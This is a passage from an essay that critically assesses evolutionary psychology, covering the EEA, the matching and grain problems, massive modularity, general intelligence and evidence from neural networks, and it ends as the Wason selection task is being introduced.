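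Food aversions are more informative, and they counted against Profet's version. Flaxman and Sherman found that pregnant women's strongest aversions were to meat, fish, poultry and eggs, not vegetables. They proposed that the sickness mainly protects mother and embryo from microbes in animal foods, at a time when the mother's immune defences are weaker. Gould and Lewontin had objected to this practice of replacing one failed adaptive explanation with another. By Lakatos's criterion, the replacement counts as progress if it successfully predicts new facts.

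The hypothesis that morning sickness protects the embryo from harmful foods has some support. Flaxman and Sherman compared 20 traditional societies where observers had reported morning sickness with seven where they had not. The seven were less likely to have animal products as staples and more likely to have only plants, chiefly maize. A simple hormonal account gives no reason to expect this difference. But seven societies is a small sample, and anthropologists who didn't report morning sickness may not have asked about it.

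If nausea protects the embryo, relieving it should do some harm. Millions of women took the anti-nausea drug Bendectin, and large studies found no increase in birth defects. A defender of the adaptation can reply that refrigeration has made the protection unnecessary. That may well be true, but then the drug data can't count against the hypothesis. A study in places where meat still spoils quickly would be a fairer test.

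More recently, Marlena Fejzo and colleagues linked the sickness to GDF15, a hormone that the fetus and placenta release into the mother's blood. Women with higher levels before pregnancy tend to suffer less, apparently because their bodies are used to the hormone. This helps explain how the sickness arises and why some women have it so badly. It doesn't settle why the response evolved, since the sickness would have a mechanism whether it was an adaptation or a by-product.

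The protective hypothesis therefore remains plausible, but timing and miscarriage, the two facts people most often cite for it, are weak evidence against the by-product account. Most of the evidence that favors it over that account comes from what women avoid eating, and the hypothesis was revised to fit part of that evidence.

### A familiar warning on LessWrong

Yudkowsky's readers on LessWrong knew about these problems. In 2010, they debated a long list of pitfalls in evolutionary psychology, aimed mainly at amateurs on the forum who made up evolutionary explanations. The list included the possibilities that a trait was a by-product rather than an adaptation and that the necessary mutations never arose, as well as people's habit of choosing a conclusion first and finding a story for it afterwards. It also included a distinction between explaining a familiar trait and predicting an unknown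 one. On this view, evolutionary ideas could be useful for prediction, but ordinary research would have to establish whether the behaviour existed, and even then its origin would remain uncertain.

Some members thought the warning was unnecessary because professional evolutionary psychologists already knew all this. Another complained that the forum seemed to get at least one such post a month.

So the people around Yudkowsky had heard the case against adaptive storytelling, though that doesn't mean they acted on it. Yudkowsky's remark that the adaptationists usually win is defensible as methodological adaptationism, a bet about where to look first. But it isn't evidence that a particular human trait is an adaptation, and an argument about AI that relies on such a trait's history still has to supply that evidence.

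## Can the ancestral environment be known well enough?

To explain a mental trait as an adaptation, a researcher has to make claims about the conditions in which it evolved. In a 1969 book about infants' attachment to their mothers, the psychiatrist John Bowlby called these conditions the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA), now the usual term. Babies cry when their mothers leave the room, even if nothing there can hurt them. Bowlby argued that this behaviour had protected infants from predators, and that no civilised environment resembles the one in which it evolved.

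According to Laland and Brown's *Sense and Nonsense* (2002), researchers who took up the term "EEA" generally meant the Pleistocene world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Tooby and Cosmides's *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) gave a more exact definition, in which an adaptation's EEA is a "statistical composite" of the ancestral conditions that affected it, weighted by how often each condition occurred and how much it mattered to reproduction.

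### What the definition gains and costs

The composite works like a weighted average. A trait spreads if

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … > 0

where each f is the share of the ancestral population that lived under some condition, and each d is the difference the trait made to reproduction there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wariness of snakes raised reproduction by 10% for the one person in twenty who lived among venomous snakes, and lowered it by 0.2% for everyone else, who wasted time avoiding harmless ones. The average effect is 0.05 × 10% − 0.95 × 0.2%, or about +0.3%. If people moved and intermarried between regions, the wariness would tend to spread, although it did most of its bearers slight harm.

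This definition doesn't require the past to have been uniform, and the conditions can be as complicated as they need to be. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a kangaroo rat whose danger from predatory birds depends on its sex, the season, the clouds and the phase of the moon.

But a definition that fits every possible past yields no predictions by itself. To make a prediction, a researcher needs the values of f and d for people whose births and deaths nobody recorded. The old picture of life on the savannah was crude, but it did rule some things out.

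Tooby and Cosmides often reason from adaptations back to the past. Eyes are evidence that ancestral environments had light, and immune systems are evidence of disease. In the same way, they take men's sexual jealousy as evidence that ancestral women were sometimes unfaithful. They admit that this sounds circular, since researchers also use the past to discover adaptations. They reply that, as in algebra, a researcher with more reliable inferences than unknowns can solve for all the unknowns.

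Evidence about the ancestral environment helps show that a trait is an adaptation only if it is independent of that trait. If the only evidence of ancestral infidelity is that men are jealous now, infidelity can't support the claim that jealousy is an adaptation to it. Anatomy provides more independent evidence. Male primates tend to have large testes for their body size in species where females mate with several males, and men's are much smaller than chimpanzees', so ancestral women were probably less promiscuous than chimpanzees. The comparison doesn't show how often they were unfaithful, or whether jealous men left more children.

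### Varied habitats and societies

The anthropologist Robert Foley objected in 1995 that human ancestors belonged to several species, with different bodies, diets and habitats. He added that hunting and gathering as anthropologists have recorded it probably appeared late in that history. In 1998, William Irons proposed the narrower idea of an "adaptively relevant environment", which includes only the features of the surroundings that an adaptation needs in order to work. A modern city may have some of these features and lack others.

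This objection fails against the formal definition. Irons's proposal is close to what Tooby and Cosmides had written in 1990, when they were already complaining that critics misrepresented them as believing in a simple and constant Pleistocene. The objection has more force against the picture they use in practice. In *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, they describe our ancestors' nomadic bands as kin-based and say that people would rarely, if ever, have seen more than 1,000 others at one time.

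Some of that picture is doubtful even for recent foragers. In 2011 Kim Hill and colleagues examined 32 present-day foraging societies and found that most members of a residential band were not close genetic relatives. A theory that explains generosity by the presence of kin therefore depends on which sort of band our ancestors lived in. Buller adds in his Scientific American article *Four Fallacies of Pop Evolutionary Psychology* that hunter-gatherers' ways of life vary considerably even within the regions of Africa where early humans lived.

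Buller also doubts that social conditions stayed stable for long enough to shape specialised mechanisms. The philosopher Edouard Machery and the anthropologist Clark Barrett replied that predators and prey keep changing each other's circumstances and still evolve adaptations. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends Buller on the grounds that he denies only that such contests are likely to produce organ-like, special-purpose adaptations. Bat sonar seems to be a counterexample, because it is highly specialised and some of the moths that bats hunt have evolved ears that detect it. However, the physics of echoes stayed the same throughout that contest, and it is hard to name anything as constant in human social life.

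### One problem or many?

Even if researchers agreed on what ancestral life was like, they could not work out from that how many mental mechanisms to expect. Philosophers call this the grain problem. Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, both philosophers, asked whether choosing a mate is one problem or several smaller ones, such as judging health, deciding when to leave a partner and dealing with infidelity. Each of these divides further. If selection produces a separate mechanism for each problem, the number of mechanisms depends on the number of problems, and nothing in the environment fixes that number.

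Anthony Atkinson and Michael Wheeler pointed out that the same difficulty affects the mind. Researchers can describe its mechanisms coarsely or finely too, so they have to match one nested list against another. Tooby and Cosmides came close to conceding the point in 1990. They estimated that humans have hundreds to tens of thousands of adaptations, depending on whether the person counting prefers to lump or split them, and a range that wide is a weak prediction.

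Describing an adaptive problem more finely requires evidence that is in short supply. Buller notes that every sexual species has to attract mates, and that male bowerbirds do it by building bowers, hangingflies by offering captured prey, and sedge warblers by singing. "Attract a mate" is therefore too vague to suggest any particular human mechanism. A more precise statement would be more useful, but Buller thinks nobody has the evidence to support one. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* similarly concludes that the proposed solutions to the grain problem seem to require detailed information about the EEA.

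Experiments on living people offer a way around uncertainty about the ancestral environment. Tooby and Cosmides initially left open whether their proposed mechanism for recognising siblings did anything besides preventing incest. In a 2007 study with Debra Lieberman, they found that the same cues to kinship predicted both sexual aversion to siblings and willingness to help them. The researchers inferred that a single system estimates kinship and supplies the result to two others, one governing sexual aversion and the other governing help.

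This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the grain problem makes research hopeless. Thinking about ancestral problems suggested which cues to look for, but experiments were needed to settle whether to expect one kinship estimator or two. The reply therefore doesn't help anyone who derives a large number of modules from the number of ancestral problems, because they claim to know the answer before the experiments.

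### How much do we know about ancestral minds?

Buller thinks that even a perfect description of the Pleistocene environment would not be enough, because the problems an animal faces depend on what sort of animal it already is. In an example he borrows from Lewontin, thrushes break snail shells on stones, so the stones at the foot of a tree matter to them, whereas woodpeckers depend on the bark. Selection can also only modify existing traits, so to predict what it produced, a researcher would have to know the minds it started with, and those minds left little evidence.

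Tooby and Cosmides reply that we know thousands of relevant facts about our ancestors with certainty. Our ancestors had two sexes, nursed their young, met venomous snakes, caught parasites, and risked having unhealthy children if they mated with siblings. They also looked at things that interested them, so a person could learn what interested others by following their gaze. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen used that last fact to guide his research on how children infer what other people want.

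The list is sound, but most of the facts on it are also true of other primates. These facts are more useful for explaining disgust or gaze-following than how people negotiate a marriage.

Tooby and Cosmides add that a hypothesis about the mind can be worth testing even if it starts from a feature of the past that is only possible. This is a fair defence of the EEA as a source of ideas. Their example is research on probability. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy people. Most people badly misjudge the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. Evolutionary psychologists reasoned that hunter-gatherers encountered events one at a time and never saw a percentage, so the researchers restated such problems as counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive, along with about 95 of the 990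 who are healthy, so the chance is 8 in 103, or roughly 8%.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that the change raised correct answers from about 4% to about 24%. Critics replied that counts simply make it easier to see which group is part of which, and that this would help a general reasoner just as much. So the discovery about people is useful, but it does little to confirm the guess about ancestral life that led to it.

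### Selection since the Stone Age

If human minds have changed since the Pleistocene, even perfect knowledge of that period would give us an imperfect description of them. Buller points to studies in which selection radically altered a population's life-history traits, such as the age at which animals start to breed, within 18 generations, which would be about 450 years for humans. Farming and cities have changed what it takes to acquire resources, find allies and raise children.

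Tooby and Cosmides answer that the complexity of the change is what matters. In the simplest model, the natural logarithm of a gene variant's odds rises each generation by s, the variant's proportional advantage. A variant therefore takes about 11.5/s generations to rise from 0.1% of the population to 99%. At 25 years per generation, that is about 5,750 years if the advantage is 5%, and nearly 29,000 if it is 1%. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so there has been time for a single strongly favoured variant to spread. A mechanism that needed twenty variants, each with a 5% advantage but useful only once the previous one had spread, would take about 115,000 years. Variants that can spread at the same time need far less time, as does a trait that only has to become stronger or weaker.

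Lactase persistence, the ability of adults to digest milk, is the standard example of recent evolutionary change, but it also shows how hard it is to reconstruct selection pressures. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues compared ancient DNA with milk residues on thousands of fragments of European pottery. People had used milk for millennia before the genetic variant for lactase persistence became common, around 1000 BC, and the amount they used did not explain when the variant spread. Famine and disease, which make undigested milk more dangerous, explained the timing better. Researchers knew the gene, the food and the approximate date, and still had to revise the usual account of why selection favoured the trait.

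Ancient DNA has since revealed much more recent selection. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years, together with DNA from 6,510 living people. They reported 347 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. Many of the clearest cases involve immunity, diet or skin colour. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, for example, rose in frequency from about 0% to 20% in 4,000 years.

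The claims about behaviour are more controversial. Akbari and colleagues also found trends in variants now associated with lower risk of schizophrenia, higher intelligence-test scores and more years of schooling. To detect such trends, researchers add up the tiny effects of many variants, and a slight bias in each can produce a large false signal, as happened with height. Several teams reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller, but in 2019 two groups showed that most of the signal disappeared when they used data less affected by differences in ancestry. Akbari and colleagues caution that they don't know which traits were useful in the past. If selection favoured the variants linked to schooling in the Bronze Age, it did so because of some other effect they had.

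This evidence contradicts the slogan that modern skulls house a Stone Age mind, if the slogan means that nothing relevant to behaviour has changed. But a shift in the frequencies of existing genetic variants is not a new mental mechanism, and no genome scan has found evidence of one.

### The matching problem

Subrena Smith thinks that the difficulties go beyond missing details. Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argues that the programme can't justify its inferences between ancestral and present minds. In her summary of the argument, ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), she sets out what a researcher would have to do:

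1. Show that a present mechanism has the function for which selection favoured an ancestral one.
2. Show that it has this function *because* it descends from the ancestral mechanism.
3. Establish which present mechanisms descend from which ancestral ones.

Smith calls this the matching problem. The second step is the hardest, because similar experiences might build similar circuits in each generation without any inherited design for them. For instance, ancestral and modern men might both have been jealous because they learned what they could lose through a partner's infidelity.

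She also does not think researchers can start by matching behaviour. Two behaviours with the same effects may have different causes. Matching behaviours by their evolved function assumes what the researchers want to prove. Matching them by their psychological cause is circular, because researchers identify that cause by the behaviour it produces.

In ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen accepts most of Smith's premises but denies that her conclusion follows. Smith finds it highly plausible that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it and birds do too. Hagen replies that this comparison between species is a solution to the matching problem. If related species share a trait through common descent, our ancestors had it, and psychologists can make the same comparison for maternal care, spatial memory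 or the avoidance of disease.

Hagen concedes that the comparison cannot be made for traits found only in humans, such as language. He hopes genetics will eventually help and mentions changes near *FOXP2*, a gene whose rare mutations disrupt speech, but he calls such evidence suggestive at best. For now he relies on inference to the best explanation, in which scientists may accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence without directly confirming each of its implications.

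The biologist Jerry Coyne replied more bluntly on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020). Coyne considers much evolutionary psychology untestable storytelling, but thinks Smith's standard would rule out evolutionary explanations of any trait in any creature. He suggests comparing humans with other primates and testing whether, say, less promiscuous men have fewer children. His second suggestion would not satisfy Tooby and Cosmides, who insist that reproduction today is irrelevant to why an adaptation exists. They compare measuring it to studying today's wind to explain the Grand Canyon's layers of sediment.

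Smith had anticipated the complaint about double standards. She says that biologists studying other traits can use experiments, fossils and close living relatives, and that evolutionary psychologists mostly can't. Hagen's examples show that they sometimes can, so "impossible" is too strong. Smith's objection still applies to human mechanisms with no obvious counterpart in other species, including many of the social mechanisms that the Santa Barbara programme is best known for.

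### Mismatch

A mismatch occurs when a trait that was useful in one environment does harm in another. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea but is now often a row of hotels. Biologists can test this explanation by switching off the lights. Conservationists routinely use the idea of mismatch. ProSocial World (2024) notes that many species are declining because they cope badly with environments that people have altered, while others do so well in them that people consider them pests.

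Smith's objection may also apply to mismatch claims. Maung's *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (2024) applies Smith's argument to theories of mental disorder, including those that blame a mismatch between evolved mechanisms and modern life. How much we need to know about the past to support a mismatch claim depends on how specific the claim is.

The taste for sugar, which writers on AI also use as an analogy, can be explained with very little knowledge of the ancestral environment. Newborn babies respond to sweetness with pleasure before they could have learned to, and other primates like it too. Cats, which live almost entirely on meat, have a broken copy of a gene for the sweet receptor. This is the kind of comparative evidence that Hagen asks for, and it links the preference to diet without any knowledge of Pleistocene social life. The explanation also doesn't require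 knowing exactly how scarce sugar was, only that it was harder to get than it is now. The Hadza of Tanzania, who still hunt and gather, eat a good deal of honey in some seasons, but they have to climb trees and face bees to get it.

People share money with strangers in anonymous experiments, even when they will never meet again. Some evolutionary psychologists call this a mismatch. Tooby and Cosmides (2000) contrast an ancestral world of about 200 relatives and friends with a modern city of 50,000 strangers, and in the smaller world nearly every act of generosity might have been repaid. The economist Ernst Fehr and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected in 2003 that foragers do meet strangers they may never see again, and that people in experiments behave differently when they expect another meeting. If ancestral people often had both one-off and repeated encounters, selection could have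 favoured the ability to tell them apart.

In computer simulations published in 2011, Andrew Delton and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, found that agents evolved to be generous even when they believed an encounter was probably a one-off, because wrongly dismissing a lasting partner did them more harm than being generous once for nothing. The result makes the evolutionary explanation of generosity less sensitive to how often our ancestors met strangers. It still assumes inherited machinery for weighing those two mistakes, and the matching problem remains unsolved for that specifically human machinery.

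## Is the mind a collection of evolved modules?

Even a researcher who knew everything about ancestral life would have to work out what sort of mental machinery selection built in response. Proponents of the Santa Barbara programme expect many modules. Critics have disputed this claim for decades, partly because the two sides often mean different things by "module".

### Two meanings of the word

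The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularized the word "module" with his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that he thought typical of modules. A module handles one kind of subject matter. It starts automatically, finishes within about half a second and produces a fairly simple result, while its intermediate steps stay hidden from consciousness. It sits in fixed brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a regular schedule. Most importantly, it is encapsulated, so it can't draw on what the person knows outside it.

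The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the knowledge seems not to reach whatever part of the visual system judges length. Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this, but that reasoning did not.

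Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker kept the word "module" but dropped most of the properties on the list. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby used "modules" as another name for instincts, evolved circuits and mental adaptations. Pinker defined a module by what it does with information. In this wider sense, a module is any functionally specialised mechanism, and it may be slow, conscious and able to use information from the rest of the mind.

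The anthropologist Dan Sperber defended "massive modularity", the thesis that reasoning and decision-making are modular too, in 1994, and his *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) cheerfully calls it "extremist". The label was never popular. Pinker, whose comments appear in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), nevertheless believed that Fodor had coined it as a term of abuse and that no evolutionary psychologist had ever used it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers preferred a compromise, and his *Moderately Massive Modularity* (2003) describes a mind that is massively but not wholly modular. By 2006 he had cut Fodor's nine features of modules to two: damage can knock out a module while leaving the others working, and the rest of the mind can't inspect its internal operations.

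### Would a general-purpose mind fail?

Evolutionary psychologists have three main arguments for expecting many specialised mechanisms, and the simplest is that specialists do better work. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, give the example of desert ants, which wander a long way in search of food and then walk straight home, often without landmarks. An ant can do this by keeping a running total of its movements. If d₁, d₂, … dₙ are the stretches it has walked, each with a length and a direction, then the way home is

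−(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north from its nest must walk 50 metres roughly southwest to get home. A circuit that does only this calculation can be small, fast and reliable. Our ancestors also faced many recurring problems, so Cosmides and Tooby expect natural selection to have given us many specialised circuits.

The philosopher Richard Samuels objected in 2000 that specialized innate knowledge could explain the mind's abilities as well as specialized machinery could. A mind could have a few general reasoning devices that draw on a large innate store of information about food, relatives and predators. Cosmides and Tooby compare the mind to a personal computer with a word processor, a spreadsheet and an address book. The comparison fits Samuels's view better than theirs, because all those programs run on the same general-purpose processor.

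Carruthers also argues that selection can improve one part of a complicated organism without spoiling the rest only if it can change the parts separately, so he expects an evolved mind to have separable parts. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie replied in 2004 that many traits can't change separately. The developmental process that makes the rest of the body symmetrical also gives us two lungs, and there seem to be limits on how much one brain area can grow without the others growing too. Evidence that ants have modular minds wouldn't settle the matter either. The philosopher Robert Wilson noted that even if our distant ancestors had thoroughly modular minds, a long series of small changes could have produced one that wasn't.

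The efficiency argument therefore makes some specialisation likely, especially for well-defined problems such as finding the way home. It doesn't show that the specialised parts are separate mechanisms, or that reasoning uses many of them.

Cosmides and Tooby object that a content-free mind could not work out what helps it to reproduce, and they also use this objection to argue for modules. In one of their examples, the smell of dung makes a female dung fly come closer and lay her eggs, but makes a human back away. An animal cannot tell from the smell alone which response is right. Experience is a poor guide too, because a choice's effect on how many grandchildren a person has appears only decades later and may be impossible to measure.

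But this objection would not apply to a general learner with a few innate goals. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with a single learning method. Its designers gave it the rules of each game and a signal for winning, drawing or losing, and it learned to play well through games against itself. Pain, sweetness and affection could serve as that signal in an animal.

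Cosmides and Tooby could fairly reply that AlphaZero learned from millions of games, whereas a child can't learn from a fatal fall. Where lessons are rare or deadly, selection would tend to favor inborn responses, such as a fear of heights, and not only an inborn standard of success. But a single general reasoner could still have that fear and take it into account.

The remaining argument concerns the number of possibilities a general reasoner would face. Suppose somebody knows 50 facts and wants to check every combination of them for its bearing on a decision. Each fact is either in a combination or out of it, so there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. At a billion checks a second, this would take 13 days. With 100 facts, it would take about 40 trillion years. Psychologists call this rapid growth combinatorial explosion. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*,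 argue that a mechanism with a narrow job avoids the explosion because it can have information about the problem built in and ignore everything else.

People don't check every combination, but in 2005 Samuels pointed out that not using all one's information is different from being unable to reach it. A search engine can return any page in its index without reading the whole index for each query. A reasoner could likewise have access to everything it knows and use rules of thumb to look at a tiny part of it.

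Those rules of thumb needn't be innate either. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, which examined about 60 million. AlphaZero could examine so few because training had taught it which moves were worth considering. This only partly supports the general-purpose side, because the general learning method produced specialised networks. DeepMind trained a separate one for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

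### Fodor against massive modularity

Fodor took combinatorial explosion seriously but thought modules could not solve it. His book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) is a reply to Pinker's *How the Mind Works* and develops an argument he first made in 1983.

Fodor argued that anything we know might be relevant when we decide what to believe. A detective may solve a murder by remembering something about tides or the price of a train ticket. We also prefer beliefs that are simple and that disturb our other beliefs as little as possible, and we can judge these qualities only by considering the whole set of our beliefs. An encapsulated mechanism doesn't have access to the whole set, so whatever determines what we believe can't be a module in Fodor's sense.

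People often fail to connect things they know, as a collection of modules might, but this doesn't refute Fodor's argument. The argument requires only that people be able to draw on almost any part of their knowledge, which is hard to deny. Carruthers instead weakened the idea of encapsulation, so that a module may draw on some outside information as long as it can't draw on all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Fodor's argument still holds against modules as he defined them, and that Carruthers's change shows only that reasoning might be modular in some looser sense.

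Fodor's second objection was less successful. He claimed that if every mechanism accepted only its own kind of input, an unspecialised mechanism would have to sort all the inputs first. Clark Barrett answered in 2005 with a comparison to enzymes. A cell contains thousands of different molecules, and each enzyme binds to the ones that fit it without anything sorting them first. Specialised mental mechanisms could likewise select their inputs from a common pool.

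The philosopher Samir Okasha assessed Fodor's case in 2003. He thought Fodor was wrong to doubt that human cognition is an adaptation, but right that massive modularity wouldn't follow even if cognition is an adaptation. This seems correct, since someone can accept that selection produced human reasoning and still think it produced something fairly general.

### How much the functional definition gives away

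Barrett and Kurzban argue that most such criticism is beside the point because it attacks Fodor's concept of a module rather than theirs. Their 2006 paper defines a module as a mechanism that evolved to perform some function and accepts only certain kinds of input. It can still combine information from many sources or adjust its output to the context.

Barrett and Kurzban deny that this makes the idea empty, since a claim about a particular module implies that some information will affect it and other information won't. For example, when Paul Rozin and colleagues offered people fudge shaped like faeces, many were reluctant to eat it even though they knew it was fudge. Barrett and Kurzban conclude that the system that produces disgust responds to how the fudge looks, but not to the knowledge that it is fudge. Fehr and Henrich objected that people would eat it for a little money. Barrett and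 Kurzban replied that nobody normally has to pay people to eat fudge, so the disgust must still have been there.

Experiments could count against that hypothesis about disgust. It is harder to see how they could count against the general thesis, because on Barrett and Kurzban's definition it is hard to think of any mechanism that would not be a module. Most people would call the rule that lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p completely general, since it works for any subject. Barrett and Kurzban count it as domain-specific because it operates only on if-then statements. They say much the same of working memory, and conclude that no natural line separates specialised mechanisms from general ones.

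Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, accept this consequence. They write that massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic" on the functional definition, because natural selection builds organisms, including their minds, out of functional parts. They think the two sides disagreed for so long because they were describing the mind at different levels. The intentional level describes a person who knows things, wants things and pays attention. They argue that Fodor's encapsulation belongs at this level, because it means being cut off from what the person knows. The functional level describes only mechanisms with inputs and outputs, which together make up the person. No mechanism has access to everything, so it makes no sense at this level to call only some of them encapsulated.

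Pietraszewski and Wertz add that mechanisms for different tasks can share parts, much as people use the same saw and hammer to make a chair and a canoe. They think it is pointless to ask how many mechanisms the mind has, for much the same reason that the grain problem arises. They advise evolutionary psychologists to stop using the word "module" and to speak of functional mechanisms instead.

The functional definition clears up a good deal of confusion, but it also weakens the massive modularity thesis. Suppose the mind consisted of one powerful learning mechanism and a handful of drives. Selection would have built each of these to do something, each would accept some inputs and not others, and nearly all tasks would share the learning mechanism. Such a mind would be massively modular under this definition. The thesis would then add hardly anything to the weak evolutionary claim, and nobody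 could use it to argue against the Standard Social Science Model.

Pietraszewski and Wertz also claim that content-neutral machinery can't cope with real problems such as finding food or keeping allies. This claim doesn't follow from Darwin and needs support from the arguments about efficiency, goals and combinatorial explosion. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, objects for a similar reason that their solution glosses over important empirical questions. He says that most supporters of massive modularity have meant not only that mechanisms are functionally specialised, but also that each is restricted to a particular domain. Some of their opponents, too, have been arguing about domains and not about Fodor's encapsulation. If Egeland is right, the two sides disagree about how the mind works, and better vocabulary won't resolve their disagreement.

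### General intelligence

The most familiar evidence for a general ability comes from mental tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found that scores on almost any two mental tests correlate positively, including tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial puzzles. A single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in a varied set of tests. We would have no reason to expect these correlations if the mind were made of unrelated modules.

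A mind made of modules that share some parts would easily produce correlated test scores. Suppose each test score is the sum of 10 independent components that vary equally from person to person, and two tests share 4 of them. Their scores will then correlate at 4/10, or 0.4, although no component is "intelligence". The Stanford Encyclopedia offers this kind of sharing as a reply to the objection from *g*.

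The objection also has a more basic problem, because the correlations concern differences between people, whereas massive modularity is a claim about the design people share. Well-nourished people may have both stronger hearts and stronger lungs than malnourished people, but the heart and lungs are still separate organs. So *g* doesn't refute massive modularity. But if some components contribute to vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial puzzles alike, they are about as general as anything a believer in general intelligence had in mind, which is awkward for the reply.

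Yudkowsky's objection, that people learn many tasks their ancestors never faced, is harder for the programme to answer. Cosmides and Tooby accept that this ability needs explaining and distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems well, such as the ant's ability to navigate. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to exploit conditions that are new, local or temporary. They think humans have both, and that dedicated intelligence accounts for a very large share of human thought. They consider improvisation a deep puzzle because it is so hard to build and evolve.

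Cosmides and Tooby's tentative solution has two parts. The first comes from the psychologist William James, who argued in 1890 that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. Each additional circuit widens the range of problems a mind can solve by combining circuits. The second is what they call a "scope syntax", a set of adaptations that keep track of where and when information holds. For example, a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone must use that idea within the game without believing it, and a hunter who learns that a river is low must remember that this is true only for now.

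A scope syntax is a good idea, and something in the mind surely does this job. But it has to work on information about bananas, rivers and everything else, which makes it general machinery in the ordinary sense. Carruthers has the same difficulty explaining thoughts that combine several domains, and suggests that language brings them together. Both proposals put something at the centre of the mind that handles almost any content. So even on these accounts, the interesting question is how much the general part does, and Cosmides and Tooby's estimate that it does relatively little is a guess.

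### Specialised parts without evolved modules

The loss of a single ability after brain damage shows that an adult brain has a specialised part, but not where the specialisation came from. This limits the evidence for evolved modules from neuroscience, which once looked like the best place to find them. Brain damage can take away the ability to recognise faces, or to see movement, and leave the person otherwise normal, but it can also take away the ability to read. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and Cosmides and Tooby themselves count it as a by-product, so nobody thinks selection built a reading module. Literate adults nevertheless have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, and they must have acquired this specialisation by learning to read.

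Many brain regions are less specialised than they first seemed. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to speech, also helps people to recognise and organise actions. Michael Anderson calls this neural reuse, and argues that most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in many tasks. He points out that this doesn't rule out functional modules, because two mechanisms can run on the same tissue just as two programs can run on the same chip. But because regions are reused, a bright spot on a brain scan is poor evidence for a module.

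Researchers can now watch specialisation arise in artificial neural networks. Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained only on objects were bad at recognising faces, and vice versa. When they trained one network on both, it developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nobody had designed it to. Cosmides and Tooby could welcome the first result, since it suggests that faces and objects call for different processing. But the separate systems came from training, so efficient specialisation doesn't have to be innate.

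Language models show something similar. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) took a method that neuroscientists use to locate the language areas of the human brain and applied it to 18 models. They found units that responded selectively to language. Disabling those units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not. For reasoning and social understanding, they found specialised groups of units in only some models. The evidence for modules in people is also weakest in roughly these areas, though it would be rash to read much into the resemblance.

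The transformers behind these models also bear on combinatorial explosion. In standard attention, a transformer's central operation, the network compares each piece of a text with every earlier piece. A text of *n* pieces takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, or half a million for 1,000 pieces, whereas checking every combination of pieces would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks. A mechanism can therefore let every item in its input affect the result with a feasible amount of computation. This is still far from the reasoning that Fodor described, because a model's input doesn't include everything it has learned, and models often fail to use relevant facts that they can state when asked. But it is a working counterexample to the claim that only mechanisms closed off from most information can finish in time.

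None of this shows that brains learn the same way, since training adjusts every connection in a network by a procedure that brains may not be able to carry out. Some experiments have narrowed the gap between the amount of data that networks and children need. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child from the age of six to 25 months. When the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking life. Learning some common nouns evidently doesn't require a specialised innate mechanism for learning words.

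Vong and colleagues had to give the network a goal, which was to match words to the scenes in which the child heard them. Nobody gave the child this goal, so the child must already have been interested in faces, voices and the things other people were looking at.

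## Does the Wason selection task reveal a cheater detector?

The best-known evidence for an evolved module in human reasoning comes from a puzzle with four cards. The psychologist Peter Wason devised it in the 1960s to test whether people reason logically, and most of the people he tested failed. Leda Cosmides later argued that people do better when solving the puzzle involves catching a cheater, because they have an evolved mechanism for doing so. Few critics deny that people do better in these cases, but they have at least four other explanations for it.

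### Four cards

Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to see whether any card breaks the rule?

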